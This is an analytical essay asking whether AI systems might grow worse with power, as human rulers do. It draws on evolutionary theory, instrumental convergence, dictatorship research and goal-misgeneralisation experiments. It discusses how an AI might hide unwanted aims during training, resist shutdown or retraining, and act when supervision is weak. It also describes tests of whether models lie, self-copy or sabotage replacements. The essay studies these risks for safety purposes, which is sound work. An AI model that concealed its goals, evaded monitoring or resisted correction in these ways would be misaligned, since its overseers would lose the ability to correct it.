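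The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks subordinates killed selfish alphas for long enough to change human nature. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), he describes at least 12,000 generations of selection for tameness. Language allowed weaker men to plan a killing together at little risk to themselves, so people had to cooperate and conform to stay safe from the group. As evidence, he points to features that humans share with domesticated mammals, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors had. He admits that nobody knows how often early humans executed one another, and that nobody appears to have formally modelled when subordinates gain by killing a selfish alpha.

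This research makes the sincere revolutionary less likely but does not rule him out. Wrangham's argument is about reactive aggression, the impulsive kind, and he leaves open how it relates to planned aggression. A ruler who signs death warrants at his desk needs only the planned kind. The threat of execution may also have given people either a conscience that works in all circumstances or an alertness to punishment that fades when the danger has passed. Few of our ancestors can have been as safe from their neighbours as a president with a loyal army. If selection mostly produced alertness, such a president could grow worse without any special taste for power, because nobody could punish him.

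Hitler and Stalin also fit the story poorly. They had nearly total power and used it mainly to get more and to destroy supposed enemies, spending comparatively little on luxury or family. Hitler had no children, and Stalin reportedly refused to exchange a captured German field marshal for his own son. Yudkowsky could reply that a taste for power need not lead to the things power once brought, just as a taste for sugar need not lead to good nutrition. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory fit dictators who keep harems and dictators who live austerely equally well. A more testable prediction is that most people enjoy power over others even when they have no use for it and received it by chance, which laboratory studies of power and hormones can examine.

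Yudkowsky cites George Washington's refusal of a crown as proof that people can overcome the temptation. He suggests that knowing a little history and thinking of the temptation as a sin may have been enough for Washington. But even if the offer was serious, Washington may not have been greatly tempted, because he was already rich and had no children of his own to inherit a throne. The example also shows that the theory predicts little about any particular ruler, since a tendency everyone inherits can't explain why only some people overcome it.

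### Power as a means to almost any goal

An AI might seek power even without an evolved taste for it. A goal is instrumental if an agent pursues it for the sake of something else, and instrumental convergence is the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). These goals include staying in operation, which is Soares's example, and acquiring money, information and computing power. Yudkowsky accepts this argument. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced a version of it in order to respond to it. In that version, an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't need to hate you to harm you, because you are made of atoms it could use to make paperclips.

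Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In the model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. It scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and chooses the course with the highest probability-weighted average score. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the scores at random, without favouring any outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn scores is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

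Real options seldom line up so neatly. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two options, a veto and a boost. The veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, with each of the others at 1/12. The better option depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent's goals | Expected score with the veto | Expected score with the boost |
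|---|---|---|
| One outcome scores 0, the rest score 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome scores 1, the rest score 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please therefore prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

The difficulty disappears with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent of this kind wants, it can't expect to do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theory therefore predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of total control than about one with many rivals of similar strength, because a bid for power by the second AI is risky and could lose it other things it wants.

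*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help David Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, we would have to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

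Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They treated shutdown as a state the agent can't leave and showed that, under most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either developers can remove the threat by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

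Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to current systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the objection, but if the testing claim is right, it is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

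The argument from instrumental convergence requires an AI that pursues goals consistently over long periods. Those goals would have to omit or underweight enough of what people care about. The AI would also need a realistic chance of gaining something close to total control, and be willing to accept the risks and losses involved. None of this requires power to change the AI's goals. Keeping its present goals is itself a convergent instrumental goal, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. An AI with good goals would therefore have a reason to protect them as it gained power, which the sincere revolutionary lacked because he did not know that his own goals might change.

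### Patterns learned from human writing

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that people would design, but developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such training could pass on human goals along with human language. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and so to imitate the person writing it. The texts come from people with a vast range of personalities, many of whom would deceive their operators to gain freedom or preserve themselves if they were in the AI's position. On this argument, models would absorb goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, and nobody can anticipate every character a model might imitate in a new situation.

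A language model can write convincingly about bleeding without having blood, and it could likewise write like a tyrant without having evolved human drives. If what it writes also controls computers and bank accounts, the difference between writing like a tyrant and acting like one may not matter much to anyone else.

There is less evidence that models take on this particular pattern. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) claims that models trained mainly on human writing will inevitably reproduce its narrative conventions, such as building tension and then resolving it. Part of its evidence is that models trained on real web pages containing text and images outperform models trained on artificial pairs of the two. This suggests that human documents teach models something useful, but it does not show that a model given power will grow worse, as Macbeth does.

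*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the goals that people and models set themselves while learning. The models' choices differed from people's, and telling the models to act as human participants made little difference. In a second, quite different experiment taken from earlier work, most models again differed from people, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar biases. Neither experiment was about power, but both count against assuming that a model will have a human tendency just because its training data describes that tendency.

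Models would inherit ruler drift from human text only if they learned that pattern more strongly than the alternatives. Human writing describes Stalin, but it also describes Washington, and much of it condemns tyrants. A model would have to learn to act out the pattern as well as describe it, and to treat its own situation as similar to a ruler's. The pattern would also have to persist through the further training that developers use to make models helpful and harmless.

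If all that happened, the result would be much closer to the sincere revolutionary than to Goneril. The model would behave well as an assistant without hiding anything, and a position of power would bring out a different character. Researchers could look for this by giving a model power in a fictional scenario, because the cues in the story might be enough to bring that character out. An AI that seeks power only as a means to its goals would be harder to catch this way, since it would have no reason to seize power it knew was fictional.

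## The view that fear, flattery and ageing explain the drift

In Yudkowsky's account, the sincere revolutionary is born with the disposition that later corrupts him. On another view, rulers grow worse because of the conditions they live in. A ruler has rivals who may kill him if he loses power, his advisers are afraid to bring him bad news, and he grows old in office. If these conditions cause the drift, a ruler who escaped them should behave better, and might even improve with time.

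### Herd's argument

The alignment researcher Seth Herd defended this view in 2026, writing that "secure power probably purifies". He was asking what one person, or a small group, would do with an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Herd accepts that power and bad conduct have gone together in history, but he thinks competition for power corrupted rulers. He argues that no ruler has ever been truly safe, and that most monarchs and the people they loved risked torture and death if the monarch lost power.

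The argument depends on Herd's beliefs that nearly everyone wishes others more good than ill, and that circumstances shape how people behave and, over time, what kind of people they become. Rivalry and danger bring out defensive and competitive instincts. A ruler whom nobody could hurt would have little use for these, so his better motives should have more influence on him. He would also have decades or centuries to reflect, and an honest AI to tell him when his critics had a point.

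Herd attributes most of the suffering under dictators to greed, ignorance and incompetence. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted. In his view, a superintelligent adviser would prevent such mistakes. Its owner would also have no need to exploit anyone for labour or land, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost to himself. As an example of selfishness without much cruelty, Herd gives the Russian nobility in the last decades of serfdom, who seem to have exploited their serfs most when they faced ruin themselves. He says he knows the period only from asking AI models about it, so the example illustrates his view but is weak evidence for it.

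Herd estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as that person wants. He puts the chance of a very bad result at 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because the person might be a sadist or lack all empathy. He says that his uncertainty is large and that the psychological evidence supports him only indirectly. He also expects that the struggle for power would favour bad candidates and that the early years might be rough. He would rather slow down or pause AI development than put anyone in this position. He defends concentrated power only as possibly the least bad option, because he is more afraid of a world where many people each own an AI that could take over.

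### The debate with cousin_it

Herd developed his case by debating an opponent who writes as cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, and each revised his statement to meet the other's objections. They still disagreed when they stopped, after roughly ten rounds.

cousin_it's best example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. He was the same man in both places, with the same fears and of the same age, so neither fear nor age can explain the difference. cousin_it concludes that a ruler's treatment of people depends mostly on how much more power he has than they do. In Belgium Leopold had to work with a parliament, whereas the Congo Free State was his private possession.

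Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to take anything from anyone. cousin_it doubts that people would be safer if the ruler did not need them, because the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and they still suffered terribly. Herd points out that settlers wanted their land, so greed was at work there too. cousin_it also argues that a ruler rich enough to be generous could create new creatures more to his taste, or keep only the people he liked, and the rest would have no recourse. He could also be generous in ways people would hate, for example by imposing a religion on them for their own good.

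Readers of the debate objected to the idea that safety improves people. One argued that comfort makes people complacent, because moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant feelings that people would not choose. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish and who never meets a difficulty without asking for one. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't obvious that an adult would either. Nothing would force the ruler to reflect, and he might ask the AI for endless entertainment or for a change to his own mind that made him less likely to reflect later.

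Another reader noted that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore try to control his subjects' opinions so that they keep thinking well of him. Herd agreed that this is a real concern, though he thinks it is far less stressful than fearing that usurpers will torture your family to death. He added that the easiest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. That may be true of a ruler who wants sincere approval, but many dictators have accepted forced praise instead.

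In one of his replies, Herd took a more modest position, writing that he doesn't expect anyone's values to change and that average human values, combined with great power and intelligence, would produce good results. On this view, secure power lets people act on the goodwill they already have, because kindness then requires so little sacrifice. cousin_it doubts that there is enough goodwill, and cites homelessness, which rich societies could easily reduce today.

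### From a human ruler to an AI

In Herd's scenario the ruler is human and the AI obeys him, so the argument does not directly concern an AI that holds power itself. Herd's optimism depends on the goodwill that he believes nearly all humans share. An AI would have that goodwill only if training had produced it, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Millidge is about whether training can do so reliably.

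Herd also thinks that long, secure reflection makes a person's values more consistent, which is good if those values are good on balance and very bad if they are not. The same should hold for an AI. Security would let an AI given good values act on them without distraction, but it would also give one with slightly wrong values all the time it needed to work out what they imply and pursue that instead. Herd regards badly misaligned AI as a serious risk, and cites it as one reason for wanting fewer people to build such systems.

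His argument still matters for the analogy because his reason why rulers might get worse need not apply to an AI. Fear of rivals, false information and ageing work in different ways, and an AI could be subject to one without the others.

### Fear of rivals

Dictators rarely control enough soldiers, officials and money to govern alone, so they share power with people who could remove them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, stresses that no court or other independent authority can hold the dictator and his allies to a bargain, and that either side may turn to violence. He collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. For 303 of them he could establish clearly how it happened:

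| How the leader lost power | Number of leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left office by the rules, so it does not give the odds that any particular dictator will fall to a coup. But it suggests that a dictator has more to fear from the colleagues, ministers and generals he meets every week than from crowds of protesters.

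Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office in a regular manner later suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 per cent of those removed irregularly. Those who force a ruler out have good reason to make sure the ruler can't come back.

A frightened leader may therefore do things that a safe one has no reason to do. Goemans's example is Idi Amin, the military ruler of Uganda, who began purging his inner circle in 1978. Some of his best regiments revolted, and survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent troops after them, which started a war. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanian troops had fought. The Tanzanian commanders concluded that the dead were mutineers whom Amin's side had executed and laid out to look like battle casualties.

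Fear does not explain the timing of such purges very well, however. A purge can provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent. Amin himself had come to power in 1971 after President Milton Obote tried to weaken him. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses a simple model to work out when a dictator can take the risk. Officers can attempt a coup now, which succeeds with probability p₁, or wait for a later period, when the probability would be p₂. A purge of size c takes time to have its effect, and cuts the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge if waiting is at least as good for them as acting now:

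p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁

The largest purge the dictator can carry out without provoking a coup is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1. Suppose a coup has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding today and a 50 per cent chance next year. The dictator can purge until next year's chance falls to 20 per cent without the officers moving against him. If the chance is 50 per cent in both years, even a small purge gives them a reason to strike at once.

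A dictator purges because he expects danger later, but he does it when he is relatively safe. Sudduth tested this idea on purges of the military under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and reports strong support. A leader who has just taken power in a coup has an especially good opportunity to purge, because few officers are ready to attempt another coup. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies similar reasoning to Xi Jinping's removal of Zhang Youxia, a Chinese general with combat experience whom observers had considered a close ally. Xi's motive is unclear, but a respected general who stays in a powerful post for years can build his own following.

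Greater safety might eventually make a ruler kinder, but at first it lets him attack people he was previously afraid to touch. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power in his own hands, which is the opposite of what a simple version of Herd's theory would predict.

Herd could reply that these dictators were still not safe, because even a ruler whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him can fall to an invasion or an uprising, as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi did. Svolik uses the term "established autocrats" for rulers who are safe from their allies, such as Stalin after the purges of the 1930s and Mao after 1958. That safety was not enough to make them gentle. Stalin deported whole nationalities in the 1940s, and Mao's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962 led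 to mass famine. Perhaps complete safety would have been enough, but no ruler has ever had it. If Herd's claim is only about complete safety, history can't refute it or do much to support it.

An AI could be in a threatened ruler's position without feeling anything like fear. It would need goals that shutdown or retraining would frustrate, and some means of preventing either. Developers regularly retire AI models and can alter a model's goals by further training, so a model with such goals would have an instrumental reason to preserve itself.

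Sudduth's model also suggests that such an AI would be most dangerous when supervision is weak but the AI expects close supervision next year, because it then has a reason to act now. Under close supervision, it would have little to gain from resisting, because people would notice and correct it. This assumes that the AI, like a dictator, plans that far ahead and cares about what happens after its current task.

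Goemans's figures suggest a possible remedy, because a leader who can retire in peace has less reason to fight. Developers could similarly promise in advance to store retired models instead of deleting them. This might reassure a system that wanted to go on existing. It would do less to reassure a system with a goal it couldn't pursue in storage, such as producing paperclips.

### False information

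A ruler can also harm his subjects because he doesn't know what is happening to them. Herd's example is the "Ryazan miracle". The Communist Party chief of the Ryazan region assured Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that he could triple meat production there. The chief had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years, and he killed himself in disgrace. Khrushchev wanted more meat, but his position meant that officials gained from promising him the impossible and had reason to hide the result.

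*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a formal model in which even a fully rational dictator chooses to be badly informed. In each period she is either vulnerable or safe, and she does not know which. A cautious policy protects her in both cases but has a drawback that a risky policy avoids. If she follows the risky policy while vulnerable, she will lose a power struggle. She therefore hires an adviser to find out whether she is vulnerable.

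The adviser may secretly prefer the opposition. If he thinks the dictator is vulnerable, he can tell her that she is safe, let her choose the risky policy and wait for her to fall. If he is wrong, she survives, discovers the lie and stops his wages. A competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better judge when the lie will work. Suppose the dictator is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time. An adviser whose information is right nine times out of ten can be 79 per cent sure that she is vulnerable when his information points that way. An adviser who is right only six times out of ten can be only 39 per cent sure, so he will more often find it prudent to stay loyal.

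Repression makes this trade-off worse. A dictator who has repressed her opponents is more likely to be killed if she falls, because her successor fears what she would do if she returned. With more to lose, she cares more about loyalty and accepts worse advice. Egorov and Sonin conclude that a leader may start out with brilliant people around her and end up in an "informational bubble". By then, her subordinates may be too poorly informed to warn her, even if they aren't lying.

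Egorov and Sonin think this happened to Vladimir Putin, who promoted seven of his former bodyguards to high office and ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not support the invasion of Ukraine. They describe the evidence about the decision to invade as anecdotal. They also cite statistical research finding that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their tenure, which fits the model but could have other causes, including ageing. Francisco Franco seems to be an exception, since he brought in competent reformers in 1957, nearly two decades after winning the civil war. Egorov and Sonin argue that repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then, so he had less need to put loyalty first.

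The badly informed ruler fits the asymmetry claim poorly. Yudkowsky argued that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its goals. This ruler's goals may stay the same while his beliefs become less accurate, because power protects him from correction. When he misjudges the harvest, other people go hungry and nobody dares to tell him. His competence declines as his power grows, whereas the claim implies that an AI's competence will hold up.

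Unlike a human ruler, an AI can read the harvest figures for every district itself, and a more capable system should be better at spotting contradictions in them. People do deceive AI systems, for instance with false stories meant to get forbidden help, but not out of fear. They might start lying out of fear if the system controlled their jobs or their safety. False reports could also arise within a large AI organisation, as they did in Ryazan, if one system directed thousands of others that had learned in training to report success.

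For now, AI systems flatter people more than people flatter them. Herd acknowledges that current systems are highly sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and blames the way developers train them to be useful. He expects the problem to shrink because an AI that can't separate truth from pleasing fiction would make a poor strategist or inventor. A ruler would then have to ask for flattery, and would know that he had asked. cousin_it thinks rulers will ask, because they have always wanted yes-men. Both may be right, since an AI can distinguish truth from fiction and still have learned to withhold the truth.

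### Ageing

Illness and age can impair a ruler's judgement and shorten the future he has to plan for. They can also weaken his supporters' loyalty, which depends partly on the expectation of later rewards that a dying man can't promise. Smith (2023) discusses a theory in which leaders consider the risks of coups and uprisings, both of which may increase when a leader shows signs of failing health. The theory predicts that a leader who mainly fears an uprising will share power more widely, and one who mainly fears a coup will rely on a smaller group. An ailing ruler might therefore become more or less repressive, depending on which he fears more.

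This is only indirect evidence that ageing makes rulers worse. The effect is hard to isolate because as rulers age in office, they also spend more time among enemies and flatterers. Individual cases vary. Mugabe was still in his fifties when the Matabeleland killings began, and Augustus was milder in old age than in his youth.

AI systems have nothing closely comparable to physical decline. The numbers that store what a language model has learned stay the same unless someone changes them, and a copy works as well as the original. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and its behaviour may drift during a long task, but a fresh copy starts again from the same point, which is impossible for an ageing ruler.

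The expectation of an end is easier to apply to AI. An AI system that expects to be replaced next month might, like a sick ruler, see less reason to keep a good reputation. But this is the fear of removal again, and it depends on the system's goals in the same way. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if it is replaced afterwards.

### Threatened and secure AI systems

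Fear of removal has the clearest AI counterpart of the three pressures. If insecurity is the main cause of ruler drift, the analogy gives more reason to worry about AI systems that people might shut down or retrain than about systems that no one can control. The worry would apply long before an AI had secure power, and would be strongest for a system capable enough that it might successfully resist correction, but not so capable that it could ignore the attempt.

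This also changes what developers should test for. A direct test of the King Lear problem would require safely giving an AI real power, which is much harder than threatening it. Developers can tell a fairly weak model, in a closed test environment, that they are about to replace it, and see whether it lies, copies itself or sabotages the replacement. The model might recognise the test and behave well for that reason, but the test doesn't have to put the world at risk.

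Removing the threat would be a poor solution, because the officers who frighten a dictator also restrain him, and the people who can switch off an AI likewise restrain it. If they gave up that ability so that the system would not feel threatened, they would be relying on its goals being good. A more cautious approach would keep the ability to correct the system and try to train it not to mind correction, but Soares expects that training to fail in more capable systems.

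An AI that no one could challenge would have no rivals to fear, so the argument from insecurity gives no reason to expect it to get worse. But an AI that became safe by disabling everyone who could stop it would already have done much of the harm, just as Stalin became safe from his colleagues by killing many of them. If people had willingly given it control, its conduct would depend on whether it cared about them, and they could not correct it if they had misjudged that.

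## The view that power changes options and not goals

Rulers might grow worse even without an evolved taste for power or the pressures of office. A ruler may have wanted the same things all along and lacked only the chance to get them. On this fixed-goals reading, power changes only what he can get away with. Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary is an example of the other reading, in which power changes the ruler's goals.

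### Power reveals

Robert Caro, who has been writing a biography of US President Lyndon Johnson since the 1970s, doubts that power always corrupts. "Power reveals," he says in Smithsonian magazine's *Rifling Through the Archives With Legendary Historian Robert Caro*. In the prologue to his fourth volume on Johnson, quoted in The Millions' *America's Jug-Eared Achilles*, he explains that a man seeking power must hide things from the people he needs to persuade to give it to him, and has less need to hide them as his power grows.

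Caro's main example is Johnson's record on civil rights. In Democracy Now!'s *From LBJ to Robert Moses*, he says Johnson voted with the South for twenty years and helped Southern senators plan their strategy. Johnson had much to gain from this. Southerners and their allies chaired about eleven of the Senate's sixteen main committees, and Richard Russell of Georgia, the most powerful of them, made Johnson majority leader. Another Georgian, Herman Talmadge, told Caro that Johnson had led him to think Johnson believed white and black men should be master and servant.

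When Johnson became president after John F. Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, his speechwriters advised him not to make civil rights a priority, because the Southerners could block the rest of his programme. He asked them what the hell the presidency was for, and then told Congress that the civil rights bill came first. Talmadge remembered feeling sick as he listened to the speech. Johnson signed the bill the following July. Caro thinks Johnson may have believed in civil rights all along and concealed it.

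But Johnson still depended on other people. As a senator from Texas he needed Southern votes, and as a president facing a national election within a year he also needed Northern ones. The change had also begun by 1957, when he already hoped to be president and steered a weak civil rights bill through the Senate. He would have acted in much the same way whether he was revealing a hidden conviction or responding to a new electorate.

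Johnson's conduct improved in this respect, and Caro says that power sometimes "cleanses". The fixed-goals reading predicts only that a ruler's conduct will move towards what he already wanted, which may be better than what he did before, worse, or a mixture. In the same years Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam, where Caro sees an element of unchecked power. It would be odd to say that the presidency revealed a long-held wish for that war. People may have no settled preference about some choices far removed from their earlier lives until they face them.

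Caro's own work includes a case that fits the changed-goals reading better. *The Power Broker*, his biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, describes how an idealistic young reformer came to want power for its own sake.

### The corrupt gain power

In her short essay *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra calls Sam Bankman-Fried an extreme "non-example" of corruption by power. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a billionaire in his twenties and went to prison for fraud after the exchange collapsed. Cotra thinks he was the same person before, during and after he was rich, a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce) who would keep betting double or nothing. This is her impression, and she gives no evidence from his early life. She adds that much of the danger he posed came from an ideology he sincerely held, so "corrupt" describes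 him only in part.

Cotra thinks his case illustrates a different pattern, in which "the corrupt gain power" because people who want power badly enough to sacrifice decency and their own comfort for it are more likely to get it. She suspects this pattern is more robust than power corrupting people, though she allows that flattery can distort a powerful person's judgement and that people may do harm on the way up. MPR News' *Why power entices the wrong kind of people* (2022) reports that the political scientist Brian Klaas asks in his book *Corruptible* whether power twists good people or bad people seize it.

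She points out that the two explanations imply nearly opposite advice for a good person. He should avoid power if it corrupts, but seek it if the corrupt merely tend to gain it, so that he can counterbalance them. A reader replied that the second piece of advice fails if people don't know themselves well. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that you would use power for evil. If people who would do so are much more likely to succeed, then the chance that you are one of them, if you do gain power, might be 30 to 50 per cent. Those figures require evil people to be roughly four to nine times as likely to succeed as good ones, and the reader did not say why the advantage should be so large.

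This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who gains or keeps power rather than by changes in any individual. By itself it explains why many rulers are bad, but not why they behave acceptably first and badly later. It could also explain the later decline if bad candidates hide their intentions until they are safe, as Caro argues people do while climbing to power.

Selection can also make rulers seem to grow worse in office when none of them does. Suppose there are a hundred new rulers, half of them mild and half ruthless. Each year a mild ruler has a 20 per cent chance of losing power and a ruthless one a 10 per cent chance. After ten years about 23 remain in power, and roughly three-quarters of those are ruthless. A historian who compared long-serving rulers with newcomers would find the long-serving ones worse, although no ruler had changed. Tracking each ruler over time avoids this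 mistake.

### A numerical illustration

A small model shows why the fixed-goals and changed-goals readings are hard to tell apart. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to jail a newspaper editor who criticises him. Jailing the editor would bring the ruler a gain G and do his subjects a harm H. With probability p, someone will make him pay a penalty F, such as removal from office. The weight w is how much he cares about harm to his subjects compared with his own gains and losses, so w = 0 means complete indifference. He jails the editor if

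G − pF − wH > 0

Let G = 10, F = 40 and H = 20. The table shows two rulers, one who becomes safer and one who comes to care less.

| Ruler | p | w | G − pF − wH | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals, before his power is secure | 0.3 | 0.2 | −6 | Restraint |
| Fixed goals, after his power is secure | 0.05 | 0.2 | +4 | Abuse |
| Changed goals, early in secure power | 0.05 | 0.6 | −4 | Restraint |
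| Changed goals, later in secure power | 0.05 | 0.2 | +4 | Abuse |

In both cases the public sees a ruler who tolerated the editor and then jailed him.

Good conduct under constraint is even less informative than this suggests. When p is 0.3, a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still leaves the editor alone, because 10 − 12 is −2. We can't tell from his restraint whether w is 0, 0.2 or 0.6, only that he doesn't enjoy his subjects' suffering so much that w is below −0.1. When p falls to 0.05, only rulers with w above 0.4 leave the editor alone, so power now reveals something about how much they care, as Caro says it does.

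At p = 0 the line rises to 0.5. Glaucon imagines this situation in Plato's *Republic* (in *The Complete Plato*). He proposes giving a just man and an unjust man the power to do whatever they like, and predicts that both will follow their own interest, because he thinks only the force of law keeps people just. In the model's terms, he thinks everyone's w is below 0.5. If he were right, giving people power would reveal that they are selfish but would not help anyone tell a good candidate from a bad one.

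A ruler can also start to abuse people without becoming safer or more callous. If a new option raises G from 10 to 20 while p stays at 0.3 and w at 0.2, the result is again +4. Fear can also raise G, because a frightened ruler gains more from jailing a dangerous rival than a relaxed one would. A new police force can do the same, as can a technology that makes an old ambition achievable. This version is the most relevant to AI, since a more capable system will find options that a weaker one could not have considered, even if people watch it just as closely.

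### Unguarded moments

To tell the readings apart, an observer needs to know how much the ruler cared before his power was secure. The best evidence is how he behaved when nobody could reward or punish him for it. Caro gives such evidence for Johnson, who at 20 and 21 couldn't afford to continue at college and took a job teaching at what people called "the Mexican school", in a small Texas town near the border. According to Caro, no teacher there had ever cared whether the children learned, but Johnson did. He considered English so important that he spanked boys who shouted in Spanish during baseball games at recess.

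The children could do little for an ambitious young man, so Johnson's effort probably reflected concern for them, though he may also have wanted to impress whoever ran the school. That concern is limited evidence of a view on voting rights, and thirty-five years passed before he became president.

In *Life of Sulla, 30*, Plutarch describes a ruler who seemed to grow worse with power. As a young man, Sulla was cheerful and easily moved to tears of pity, and he used his early successes moderately. After his victory in Rome's civil war, three thousand enemies at Antemnae asked for mercy. He promised to spare them if they attacked others on their own side. They did, but he had the survivors of both groups, about six thousand people, killed in the circus while he addressed the Senate nearby. He told the senators to ignore the screams. Plutarch contrasts Sulla with his rival Marius, who was harsh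 from the start and grew harsher with power. Plutarch leaves open whether high office changed Sulla's nature or revealed a baseness already there.

Sulla's tears are weaker evidence than Johnson's teaching, because Sulla gave up nothing by feeling pity. Conduct at an unguarded moment reveals most when the person had something to gain by behaving badly, or gave up something to behave well. Such moments are rare in the lives of careful politicians. Biographers also usually look for them after they know how the person ruled, and they can find both kindness and cruelty in a childhood. A fairer test would be to collect the evidence first and then predict how the person will rule.

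Timing is another clue to whether a ruler's goals have changed. In the model, the ruler with fixed goals jails the editor soon after he becomes safe, while the one whose goals change is safe for some time before he does it. The emperor Tiberius, who ruled Rome for about twenty-three years, seems to have grown worse in stages. He was restrained while his heirs Germanicus and Drusus lived, less so during the remaining years of his mother's life, and worst after the fall of Sejanus, a minister he had both loved and feared. This pattern fits the view that Tiberius did what he had always wanted as each restraint disappeared. But bereavement and betrayal can also harden people, and the senator Arruntius, who killed himself in the last days of the reign, thought absolute power had completely changed Tiberius.

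Removing a ruler from power would not show whether office had changed his goals. At p = 0.3, a deposed ruler with w = 0.2 behaves well whether he always cared that little or came to care that little in office. An observer would have to compare his behavior in unguarded moments before and after his time in power. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties, and remove the selection effect, by assigning power at random in experiments.

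The test would also miss people whose goals are about to change, such as the sincere revolutionary. If he later behaves badly in office, his early record is evidence that his goals changed, but no one could have used it to predict the change.

### Hidden, misdirected and altered aims in AI

An AI that behaves well in training and badly later could be like the fixed-goals ruler in the table. It would have an unwanted aim and hide it during training. In this case, F is retraining or shutdown, and p is the chance that developers notice. This is the simplest form of the King Lear problem. The AI's unguarded moments would be situations in which it believes no one will check its work. Developers can try to create such situations, but an AI that suspects every situation is a test will have no unguarded moments.

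An AI might also go wrong without hiding anything. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour in new situations, where it still pursues that goal competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in simple video games, using programs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. In CoinRun, the program controls a character that must avoid enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

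Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another experiment the researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

The experiment closest to the careers of rulers involved keys and chests. The program earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the program with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them wasted time. A revolutionary makes a similar mistake if he needs an army to free his country and keeps enlarging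 it long after the country is free. He never hid his interest in armies, and that interest did not have to change for him to become dangerous.

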